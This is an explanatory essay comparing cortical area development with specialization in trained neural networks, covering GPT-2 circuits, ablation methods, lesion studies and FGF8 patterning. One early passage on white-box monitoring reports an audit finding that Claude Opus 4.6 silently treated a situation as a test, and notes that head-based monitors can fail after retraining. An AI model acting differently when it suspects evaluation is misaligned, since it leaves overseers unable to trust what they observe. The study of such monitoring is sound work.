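# Cortical development and the stability of learned specialization in neural networks

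## The question and the two systems it compares

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts. One of its best-known results concerns GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to Mary than to John as the next word. Across 100,000 similar sentences, it gives the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the last step of this behaviour to three attention heads, small components that carry information from one word's position to another's. These heads, labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero), copy names into the model's output.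 When their copying was tested in isolation, the input name was among the five top-ranked words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Suppose someone trains GPT-2 small again on the same text and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values. The new network will almost certainly complete the sentence as well as the old one did, but it is much less clear whether anything else will carry over. The new network may contain name-copying heads, possibly in different layers, or it may reach the answer another way. If a search finds different heads, the difference may come from the search tool, because some tools give different answers when researchers apply them twice to the same network. People often confuse the questions of whether the same kind of head forms, whether it forms in the same layer, and whether the search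 tool is reliable, but answering one doesn't answer the other two.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most published circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, so researchers typically do not know whether another seed would have produced the same mechanism. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), one extra seed reached similar accuracy but had the specialized attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1.

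### Why it matters for successive models

AI developers replace their models often, and some of their safety checks now examine the models' internals. The aim is monitorability, which the *Technical primer* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The obvious way to monitor a model is to read its outputs and written reasoning, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that this will catch less as models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This has led to interest in white-box monitoring, which reads the model's internal activity directly.

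Suppose a monitor reads heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. If the network is retrained, those heads may do something else entirely, and the monitor's readings might not reveal the mistake.

What carries over to a successor network depends largely on how it was trained. Fine-tuning continues training from an existing network's weights, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuned models reuse functions their neurons acquired in the original training. A network trained from scratch does not inherit such functions. Some inspection tools are also built for a single network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two further-trained copies of the model under study to translate its internal activity into English. They applied this method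 in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

One objection is that if analysis becomes easy and automatic, developers can simply redo it for every new model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, replies that researchers would still need an account of what makes two networks alike, if only to make sense of the results. The objection seems strong for a developer with full access to its own models, but much weaker when a circuit is supposed to teach something beyond the one network. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, give the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a circuit should not count as an account of the disease until it has been found under several seeds. Redoing the analysis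 also doesn't show whether a changed result reflects a changed network or an unreliable tool.

### The cerebral cortex

The cerebral cortex is the outer layer of the mammalian forebrain. The human cortex holds 14 to 16 billion neurons in a folded sheet 2 to 4 mm thick, with a surface area of about 0.12 square metres per hemisphere. About 90% of it has six layers, which differ in their cells and connections. Layer IV is the main target of fibres from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin. Layer V sends output to structures below the cortex, and layer VI projects back to the thalamus. Neurons in the upper layers mostly connect different parts of the cortex.

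The same basic layering runs across most of the cortical sheet, with local variations that anatomists use to divide it into areas. A cortical area is a region with its own cell structure, connections and typical function. In the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, incoming fibres form a pale stripe in layer IV visible to the naked eye. The primary motor cortex has almost no layer IV. Korbinian Brodmann distinguished 52 regions by cell structure in the early twentieth century, and *Myelin and Modeling* gives a modern count of perhaps 200 human areas, distinguishable in every normal brain. Areas can also be identified by their connections. *Connectivity Fingerprints* explains that each area has a unique pattern of connections with the rest of the brain, and that a sharp change in this pattern marks a border.

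Cortical areas have finer structure within them. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle showed that the response properties of neurons stay much the same along a line perpendicular to the cortical surface but can change abruptly between neighbouring points along the surface. Neuroscientists call such a vertical group of cells a column, though they use the word for groups of several sizes.

Researchers assign functions to places in the cortex mainly by recording activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The human figures above imply roughly 60,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex, so a voxel 2 mm wide averages over roughly a hundred thousand cells or more. Single-cell recording uses a fine electrode to pick up the impulses of one neuron, usually in an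 animal and occasionally in a surgical patient. Either method can show, for example, that a place responds more to faces than to houses, but neither shows by itself that the brain needs that place to recognize faces. To show that, researchers have to disturb the tissue or study people who have lost it.

### A trained network

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a long list of numbers, a vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Every later component reads from it and adds something to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. If x is the state of the stream when it reaches a layer's heads, the state after them is

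x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

where each h is the contribution of one head. A head computes how much weight each position should give to each earlier one (its attention pattern), and moves information accordingly. After the heads in each layer come simpler neurons, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron contributes its current activation multiplied by one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap describe it. At the end the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and from the logits into probabilities.

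"Layer" means different things in the two systems. Cortical layers are strata within a single area, while a transformer's layers are successive steps of computation.

All of these operations depend on adjustable numbers called weights, 124 million of them in GPT-2 small. Training starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token in a batch of text, an error measure L records how badly it did, and gradient descent moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

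new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w),

with η setting the step size. Many thousands of repetitions make one training run. The seed determines the random starting weights and usually also the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed share architecture and text but begin in different places and meet the text in a different order. Tools for analysing a finished network often involve random choices of their own, and their seed (the method seed) is a separate matter.

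The labels of the three name-copying heads mean very little across runs. Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour, and the same is true of two neurons. Bali and colleagues list this symmetry among the obstacles to comparing retrained networks, and Trott concludes from it that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Each layer has twelve heads. Even if retraining again produced exactly two name-copying heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10, the chance that they would have the same numbers as before is 1 in 66 for the pair and 1 in 12 for the single head, or 1 in 792 overall. A claim meant to hold across runs therefore has to identify heads by what they do, or at most by their layer.

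### Ablation, patching and what a circuit claim asserts

In a neural network, a researcher can change the activity of any component, leave everything upstream untouched, and rerun the same input, which is mostly impossible in a brain. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see what the network loses. The crudest form sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average value. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activity with its average over many comparable inputs. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name was present but not which name it was.

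Activation patching replaces a component's activity with the activity it had on a different input. To test head 9.9, researchers run the network on a sentence with three unrelated names, store the head's output, and substitute it for the head's own output when they run the Mary-and-John sentence. They measure the logit of Mary minus the logit of John, which averages 3.56 in the intact network and makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. If the gap shrinks, the head was carrying information that favoured Mary. Wang and colleagues found heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with a refinement called path patching, which changes only what a component sends along chosen routes. This separates the component's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, widened the gap, which means that they normally reduce the network's preference for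 Mary, the right answer.

The details of such an intervention can decide the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that their effects on a copying task were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057). One method intervened before the layer's output projection, which mixes the heads' results, and the other intervened after it. Only the first properly isolates a head, so the disagreement reflects a faulty procedure more than a conflict between two reasonable methods. But a reader who saw only a list of important heads could not tell which procedure produced it.

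A circuit is a small set of components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out a particular behaviour. For the Mary-and-John task Wang and colleagues proposed 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that John occurs twice, others turn the name-copying heads away from the repeated name, and the copying heads output the name that remains. The claim is testable, because one can ablate everything outside the circuit and see what the rest can do. They set three standards:

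- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model.
- *Completeness*: it includes all the components that the model uses for the task.
- *Minimality*: it includes none that are irrelevant.

Their circuit did well on many of these tests but failed the hardest ones. One complication was a group of backup heads that copy names only after the regular heads are ablated.

So a circuit claim is a causal claim about one set of weights, on one kind of input, under one kind of intervention. It does not rule out other circuits that would also pass, and there is reason to suspect that these exist even within a single network. ACDC, an automated search method, works backward through a model and discards connections that seem not to matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer produced substantially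 different circuits.

### The proposed correspondence

People compare neural networks with the cortex because it is the best-studied case of specialized parts forming in a system that learns. Neuroscientists can also draw on many individuals, many species and a long clinical record of injuries, while Trott notes that most language models come without alternative seeds or intermediate checkpoints. The comparison roughly matches an individual brain to a training run, a species to an architecture, and a brain injury to an ablation. This correspondence is a hypothesis, and some parts of it have more support than others.

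The match between individuals and training runs has the most support. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image-recognition networks for each of several architectures, varying only the random starting weights, and compared the networks using methods that neuroscientists use on brains. The networks had similar accuracy, but their deeper layers differed substantially, so the researchers suggested that neuroscientists should draw conclusions from groups of networks. The match is still loose. Two runs can share every word of their training text, which is more common experience than identical twins have. But twins share a genetic programme that helps to lay out their cortex before they have seen anything, and random starting weights contain no such plan.

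The comparison between species and architectures is mostly a suggestion. Trott hopes for a "phylogeny" of models that would predict which ones share mechanisms, guided by how neurophysiologists match cell types between animals by gene expression, function and connections. But engineers can combine design features freely, so models need not share the common descent that makes a biological family tree informative.

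Of the pairs compared here, injury and ablation correspond least closely. A stroke destroys tissue throughout the affected area, including fibres that only pass through it, and the surviving brain keeps learning for months or years. In an ablation, the experimenter removes exactly the activity they chose, and the remaining weights stay fixed. Ablation followed by further training would be a closer counterpart to recovery from a stroke.

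## Specialization, modularity and localization as three separate claims

Researchers use brain injuries and ablations to argue that a part is specialized, that a function is localized, or that a whole system is modular. People often treat these as one claim, partly because they can all be true of the same system. The simpler finding that a part responds more strongly to some inputs than to others can look like evidence for all three.

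### What each claim asserts

- *Selectivity*: a part responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. This describes its activity, and does not show that the system uses the response.
- *Specialization*: a part contributes much more to some tasks than to others, as shown by intervening on it.
- *Localization*: a function depends on a small, identifiable set of parts.
- *Modularity*: parts fall into groups such that tasks within a domain share parts and tasks from different domains share few.

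Selectivity and specialization are properties of a part, localization is a property of a function, and modularity is a property of the whole system.

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 units that performs two language tasks and two arithmetic tasks, one unit might fire strongly on every arithmetic problem even though no later unit uses its output. That unit is selective for arithmetic, but the network would perform just as well without it. Another unit might have the same average activity on arithmetic and language, but during addition its activity follows the size of the numbers and the answer depends on it. The network does not use this unit for the language tasks. The unit is therefore specialized for addition, but comparing its average responses would not reveal this.

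If all four tasks run through the same ten units, each task is localized, but the units are not specialized and the network has no modules. If each task instead has its own ten units, every task is localized and all forty units are specialized. The network still isn't modular, because the two language tasks share no more units with each other than with the arithmetic tasks. A unit can also be specialized without localization or modularity. For example, one unit might matter only for addition, while addition also needs hundreds of units that every other task needs.

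A network can be modular without being localized. In a network of a thousand units, the language tasks might use one half and the arithmetic tasks the other, but five hundred units is not a small set. If each half also has spare capacity, losing any single unit changes almost nothing, so no single unit is specialized, although each half as a whole is. Modularity therefore implies specialization of the groups, and the two claims are independent only at the level of single units.

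### A selectivity index and two matrices

A common measure of selectivity compares a unit's response to its favourite class of input with its response to everything else. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used this index for image-recognition networks:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that drives it most, μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 for pictures of dogs and 2 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (a response to one class only). A unit that carries some information about many classes gets a low score, so a unit with a low score can still be informative. Winner-takes-all maps lose even more information because they label each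 place by its strongest response and drop the weaker ones.

Measuring modularity starts with the set of units that matter for each task. Ablating every unit in turn is slow in a large network, so researchers often approximate. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

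(activation on one problem − activation on the other) × (gradient of the task measure with respect to that activation).

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and that response affects the output. For each of 46 tasks, the selected set was the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

If A and B are the sets for two tasks, their Jaccard overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

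J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing the overlap for every pair of tasks gives a symmetric matrix. If the network is modular, overlaps should be much higher within domains than between them, as Han and colleagues found in six language models.

An overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance, which depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each hold 10% of a network's units will have an overlap of about 0.05, while for sets of 0.1% the figure is about 0.0005. Unequal set sizes also limit the overlap. If one task's 100 units all lie within another task's 400, the overlap is only 0.25.

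The second matrix records what happens after ablation. The entry for source task s and target task t is

L(s, t) = accuracy on t with the network intact − accuracy on t with the units for s ablated.

This matrix need not be symmetric, because the neurons for addition may matter more to subtraction than those for subtraction matter to addition. Han and colleagues left out the diagonal because removing the neurons that matter most for a task will almost inevitably harm that task, so the informative entries are the losses on other tasks.

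These losses show which units a task needs, but not which units would be enough. To test that, researchers can measure how faithful a circuit found for one task is on another, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls cross-task faithfulness. A score near 1 means the circuit performs about as well as the full network on the new task, and a score near 0 means it does no better than a network running entirely on altered inputs.

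### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists used a version of the ablation matrix long before anyone could ablate a neural network. In a single dissociation, damage to one part lowers performance on task X and spares task Y. The part may be specialized for X, or X may be harder, so that almost any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which damage elsewhere lowers performance on Y and spares X, and difficulty alone can't explain both cases. In an ablation matrix, a double dissociation appears as two large losses on the diagonal and two small ones off it.

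Deciding that a patient has "spared" one ability takes some care. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, applied three criteria for what neuropsychologists call a classical dissociation:

1. The patient does significantly worse than healthy controls on task X.
2. The patient performs within the controls' range on task Y.
3. The gap between the patient's two scores differs significantly from the gaps found among controls.

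Without the third criterion, a patient who scored just below the cut-off on X and just above it on Y would count as showing a dissociation, even if the two scores were nearly the same.

Two abilities can share much of their underlying machinery even when lesions produce a clean double dissociation. Suppose part A serves only reading and part B only face recognition, while both abilities also need either part C or its duplicate, part D. Damage to A and damage to B will produce a double dissociation. Damage to C alone will impair neither ability, because D performs the same function. Only damage to both C and D would reveal that reading and face recognition have a common basis. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) cites earlier work showing that single-lesion experiments can mislead about causes, even when they produce double dissociations.

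Associations, where two abilities fail together, have their own weakness. Two separate functions may occupy neighbouring tissue, and one stroke may destroy both.

### An example in which the two matrices disagree

A hypothetical network performs two language tasks (verb agreement and plurals) and two arithmetic tasks (addition and subtraction), scoring 90% on each. A researcher finds the ten units that matter most for each task. The two language tasks share six of their ten units, as do the two arithmetic tasks. Each language task shares only one unit with each arithmetic task, unit G, which is in all four sets. As a fraction of the distinct units in each pair of sets, the overlap is 6/14 = 0.43 within a domain and 1/19 = 0.05 between domains.

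| Overlap (J) | Agreement | Plurals | Addition | Subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plurals | 0.43 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Subtraction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 1 |

Now suppose that removing G lowers performance on every task by 40 percentage points, that removing any other unit in a task's set lowers performance on that task by 1 point, and that these losses add up. Ablating the ten agreement units then lowers performance on agreement by 49 points (G plus nine others), on plurals by 45 points (G plus the five other units the two tasks share), and on each arithmetic task by 40 points (G alone).

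| Loss in points, by units ablated | Agreement | Plurals | Addition | Subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement units | 49 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Plurals units | 45 | 49 | 40 | 40 |
| Addition units | 40 | 40 | 49 | 45 |
| Subtraction units | 40 | 40 | 45 | 49 |

Overlap is about eight times as high within domains as between them, but the losses are barely different (45 points against 40).

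The overlap matrix supports the claim that the two domains rely on mostly different units, but not the prediction that damage to the language units will spare arithmetic, because the Jaccard overlap counts every unit equally and performance depends mostly on G, which both domains share. The ablation matrix shows directly that such damage also impairs arithmetic, at least for these sets of units and this kind of ablation, but it can't show whether one shared unit is responsible or fifty. The researcher could find out by ablating the other nine units and leaving G intact. The loss would then be 5 points within a domain and zero between domains, so the best description of this network is two modules and a common hub.

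Disagreements like this also occur in real networks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits in five language models for five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, and five functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the overlaps gave no sign of a single language module. On cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than they performed functional tasks. The paper therefore found a separation in what the circuits can do, but no unified set of parts behind it.

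The 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues suggests why the overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't always predict faithfulness, which here means how well one task's circuit performs the other task. It compared tasks in GPT-2 small, including naming the country of a given capital and naming the category of a given object (for "diamonds, and other", the answer is "gems"). The circuits for these two tasks had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap value can't predict both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it, and some connections matter far more than others. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness did correlate strongly (0.86 for nodes), but overlap is informative mainly when it is very low or very high.

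### From a face-selective area to a face module

fMRI shows an area on the underside of the human brain, towards the back, that responds more to faces than to other things. The usual argument that this area belongs to a face module combines the scans with studies of unusual patients. People with pure prosopagnosia can't recognize faces but can still read and recognize objects. People with pure alexia can no longer read, though they can still write and may recognize faces and objects normally. Together they form a double dissociation. But researchers usually found these patients through their symptoms, and often tested the supposedly spared ability less thoroughly than the impaired one. Such cases show that a pure deficit can occur, but not how often similar damage causes a broader deficit or none.

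Rice and colleagues recruited patients by the location of their injury instead. All 64 had had a single stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the visual regions at the back and underside of the brain. The damage was on the left in 32 patients, on the right in 23, and on both sides in 9. At least nine months after the stroke, the patients took four matched kinds of test each for words, objects and faces. The researchers combined the results into one score per category and compared each patient's scores with those of 46 healthy people, adjusting for age.

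| Deficit relative to controls | Patients (of 64) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21 |
| Words, objects and faces | 22 |
| Two of the three categories | 15 |
| Words only | 6 |
| Objects only | 0 |
| Faces only | 0 |

Six patients had deficits only for words, and five of them met the criteria for classical dissociations from both faces and objects. Word-only deficits followed damage to either side of the brain. A separate analysis, which looked for patterns across 22 tests without first grouping them into categories, found two main dimensions. All the reading tests fell on one and all the face tests on the other, while the object tests were split between them. This pattern doesn't fit well with three independent modules for words, objects and faces.

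Of the 43 patients with any deficit, 34 showed some dissociation between at least two categories, most often because the deficit was greater for words. Deficits confined to a single category were rare.

The results weaken the inference from a selective area to a module. If face recognition had its own module in this territory, some strokes might be expected to impair only face recognition, and none of the 64 did. But the study was not well suited to finding a pure face deficit. The outer part of the fusiform gyrus, which matters most for faces, was not consistently or selectively damaged in any patient. Rice and colleagues suggest that this part may lie at the border between two arteries' territories, which would explain why pure face deficits more often follow other kinds of injury. Word deficits were also easier to detect, because healthy people read single words so quickly and consistently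 that a small slowing counts as a deficit, whereas their scores on faces and objects varied much more.

The common pattern of failure across all three categories is also hard to interpret. Rice and colleagues argue that a consistent association over many patients may point to common mechanisms, and they favour a system spread over both hemispheres. But an artery supplies much the same neighbouring tissue in most people, so strokes could damage two separate functions together in many patients. Patients with deficits in all three categories also tended to have larger strokes. The study therefore does not challenge the face area's selectivity or contradict the electrical stimulation studies that Rice and colleagues cite as evidence that the area contributes to face perception. It does rule out assuming that selectivity, or even specialization, is enough to establish a module.

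### Modules in the wiring

Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups of neurons and sparse between them. It differs from modularity as defined above, which concerns the parts that tasks share. This wiring may suggest that the groups do different jobs, but it does not establish that they do.

Béna and Goodman tested the inference in a network small enough to control completely, with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if the two had the same parity (both odd or both even) and the other if they didn't. The task is well suited to a division of labour because, in principle, each module could recognize its own digit and send the other only the digit's parity, which takes a single bit.

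The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were active. They measured structural modularity with the standard index Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected if the wiring were random. For this network

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p),

so Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the modules are fully separate. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialized. At Q = 0.4 about one possible connection in nine is active, or roughly 70 in each direction, which is far more than the task needs. The earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used modules of 100 neurons and gave sharper thresholds. On two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections active.

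The 2025 study also used three measures. The first was how well a newly trained readout could identify each digit from one module's activity. The second was how much worse a new readout trained on both modules performed when one of them was silenced. The third was how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit remained the same and the other changed. Only the second involves ablation, and it measures the loss to the new readout, not to the original task. All three gave similar results, which makes the main finding more credible, but none directly measures specialization in the strict sense.

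Further experiments showed what made specialization appear in this set-up:

- *Separable features.* The two digits had to vary independently. When knowing one digit made it easy to guess the other, specialization disappeared.
- *Scarce resources.* Specialization was strongest when neurons or connections were in short supply. If each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most. If both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules specialized once neither was large enough to recognize both digits alone.

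The architecture also affected specialization, which increased when both modules fed a common readout or when their output had to pass through a narrow layer of five neurons. Specialization could also change within a single trial. When there were many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate, so whether a module was specialized depended on when one measured it.

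This result shows that function can't in general be inferred from wiring, since a network with clearly separate wiring can lack a matching division of labour. It doesn't show that brains behave the same way. The network had two modules, one simple task and one learning rule, and the measures could only detect specialization that followed the two built-in groups. In a related result from *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels developed neurons that responded to a mixture of both, unless training also reduced the information shared between two groups of neurons.

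### Selective neurons left over from early training

Selectivity can also mislead because of a network's history. Image-recognition networks contain many neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture, and researchers once hoped these would explain how the networks work. In their position paper on training, Biderman and colleagues use them as a cautionary example, writing that such neurons turned out to damage performance and that later work explained this by showing that they were left over from early training. The two original studies support a narrower claim.

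The claim about damage comes from Leavitt and Morcos. They avoided ablating single neurons because several neurons may do the same job, in which case removing one would have no visible effect. Instead they added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized the average selectivity index, and trained 20 networks at each setting. In ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In ResNet20, trained on the CIFAR10 image set, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every network they tried. So the selectivity that networks develop on their own was harmful in ResNet18 and mostly unnecessary in ResNet20.

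The idea of a remnant comes from Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They followed ResNet-50, a larger network with four blocks of layers, through 90 passes over the ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first pass. Over the next few passes it fell quickly and levelled off in the first three blocks, but stayed high in the last.

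They then penalized selectivity in the first three blocks, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the beginning lowered the network's accuracy for the rest of training. The same penalty had little effect if it started after the first pass. When they applied the penalty early and then lifted it, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further passes. Early selectivity therefore seems to help training, though a network can make up for its absence. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective neurons provide crude shortcuts while the network is still close to linear, but they had not established the mechanism.

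Their ablations of the first three blocks are partly consistent with this account. Removing the most selective neurons did more harm early in training than late, although the trend was weak in the second block. But removing random neurons did even more harm at every stage, so the selective neurons were not the most important ones even early in training.

"Remnant" is thus a fair description of selective neurons in ResNet-50's early and middle layers, but not in its last block. There the most selective neurons mattered more than randomly chosen ones throughout training, as one would expect in layers that produce the network's choice of class. Neither study tested language models, where the neurons that interest researchers usually respond to a feature of the text rather than to one of a fixed set of answers.

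## How areas form in a cortex that starts out nearly uniform

The class-selective neurons in those image networks became selective through training, since the networks started from random weights. Cortical areas could form because cells in different places already differ before any signal arrives from the senses, or because incoming signals make similar tissue develop differently. Researchers can't tell which by looking at the early cortex under a microscope, because it looks much the same from front to back in either case.

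### Protomap and protocortex

Cortical neurons form in the ventricular zone, a layer of dividing cells deep in the embryonic brain, and then move outward to build the grey matter. In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed the protomap model, in which the dividing cells already contain a map of the future areas and their offspring carry it outward. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary proposed the protocortex model, in which the dividing cells are essentially alike everywhere. The cortex splits into areas only later, when axons (the output fibres of neurons) grow in from the thalamus, and each region develops according to the axons it receives.

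Good evidence supported the protocortex model at first. The visible differences between areas appear late in development, as Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003) explain in *Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map*. Researchers had also used viruses to label dividing cells and found that their descendants spread sideways across the cortex, which would scramble any map the cells carried. But later work in rodents showed that most or all of these spreading cells are interneurons, which come from outside the cortex. The pyramidal neurons, which make the long-range connections, move straight outward, as the protomap model requires.

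Mice that lack the gene Gbx2 provided a more direct test, because the mutation disrupts the growth of thalamic axons into the cortex. Before birth, these mice still developed regions of gene activity with borders where the borders of areas normally form later. Researchers also removed pieces of cortex at about the time the first neurons form and kept them alive in isolation. Genes that mark particular areas later became active in the right positions within these pieces. Both experiments show that part of the map forms without the thalamus.

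These results, though, cover only a handful of marker genes, not the cell structure and connections that define an area. Even some of the markers depend on the thalamus. In mice, cells in the future touch areas are already committed to producing one marker before thalamic axons arrive, but they need those axons around the time of birth to keep producing it. In primates, the future V1 produces neurons faster than its surroundings and ends up with twice as many in cross-section as the neighbouring cortex. Thalamic axons may contribute by releasing a substance that makes cells divide. If so, they act on the same cells that carry the protomap.

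The view that replaced the two models combines them. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori conclude that the cortex and the thalamus first develop their own patterns independently and then interact to produce the final map. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes much the same sequence, in which molecular gradients establish position, then borders form and thalamic axons connect, and finally smaller modules develop within each area, partly under the influence of neural activity.

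### Moving an area by moving a signal

In many parts of an embryo, a small group of cells at the edge of a tissue, called a signalling centre, releases a protein that affects how the rest develops. Biologists call the protein a morphogen if it spreads and cells respond differently to different concentrations of it. The embryonic cortex has several signalling centres. One at the front releases FGF8 and related proteins. Another, along the edge next to the future hippocampus, releases WNT and BMP proteins, and there may be a third along the opposite edge.

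In 2001, Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove tested the role of FGF8 by changing where mouse embryos produced it. Shortly after the first cortical neurons had formed, they introduced genes into the embryos' brains by electroporation, which uses electric pulses to get DNA into cells. The pups were born normally, so the researchers could examine the areas afterwards. They used the barrels as a landmark. These are clusters of cells in the touch cortex of rodents that each receive input mainly from one whisker.

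When the researchers added FGF8 at the front, the areas near the front grew, and the areas behind them shrank and moved backward. When they instead made cells release a fragment of an FGF8 receptor, which binds the protein before it can act, the borders moved forward. The barrels, which normally lie near the middle of each hemisphere, ended up in the back half after the first treatment and in the front half after the second.

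The third test placed a new source of FGF8 at the back. Some of these mice grew extra barrels that merged with the normal set, and several grew a separate second set that seemed to mirror the first. If a cell's fate depends on its distance from a source, the new source should produce a mirror image, because moving away from it means moving forward instead of backward. The shapes of the barrels also fit this explanation. Extra FGF8 at the front made individual barrels shorter from front to back, as a steeper gradient would, and less FGF8 made them longer.

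Thalamic axons connected to the extra barrels. In preliminary experiments, destroying a whisker's follicle removed the matching barrel from both sets. This suggests that the second set received input from the whiskers, but it doesn't show that the mouse used the second set. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori list the second set's effect on whisking behaviour as an open question.

A short-range signal such as FGF8 could organize a cortex that ends up much larger than a mouse's if it acts while the cortex is still small. At the developmental stage corresponding to peak FGF8 signalling in mice, the ferret's future neocortex is no bigger than the mouse's, and it outgrows the mouse's only later. The broad layout of areas is also similar across mammals. In both mice and humans, V1 is at the back, the main touch area is near the middle, and the motor cortex is in front of the touch area.

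FGF8 works partly by changing the activity of genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. In the embryonic cortex, Emx2 is most abundant at the back and Pax6 at the front. Removing Emx2 shifts the pattern of gene activity in one direction, and removing Pax6 shifts it in the other. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action on Cortical COUP-TFI*, FGF8 raises the level of the transcription factor Sp8 at the front and lowers Emx2 and COUP-TFI, which both promote the development of areas at the back. Without COUP-TFI in the cortex, the primary motor area expands greatly and the touch cortex shrinks.

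An area whose size has changed in this way can still be orderly. *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher* reports on mice with altered Emx2 expression and an enlarged V1. Moving bars of light produced responses as strong as in normal mice, and the map of the visual field had the same orientation. The map was 138% of normal size for the vertical dimension of the visual field and 143% for the horizontal.

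Mice without Emx2 also have an enlarged source of FGF8 at the front, so some of the effects of losing Emx2 may come from the extra FGF8. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori could not yet say whether Emx2 acts on FGF8, FGF8 acts on Emx2, or both.

### From smooth gradients to borders

In the embryonic spinal cord, pairs of transcription factors suppress each other, which turns a gradient into a sharp border. Emx2 and Pax6 do not seem to do this in the cortex. Their gradients stay gradual as development proceeds, yet some adult areas have abrupt edges.

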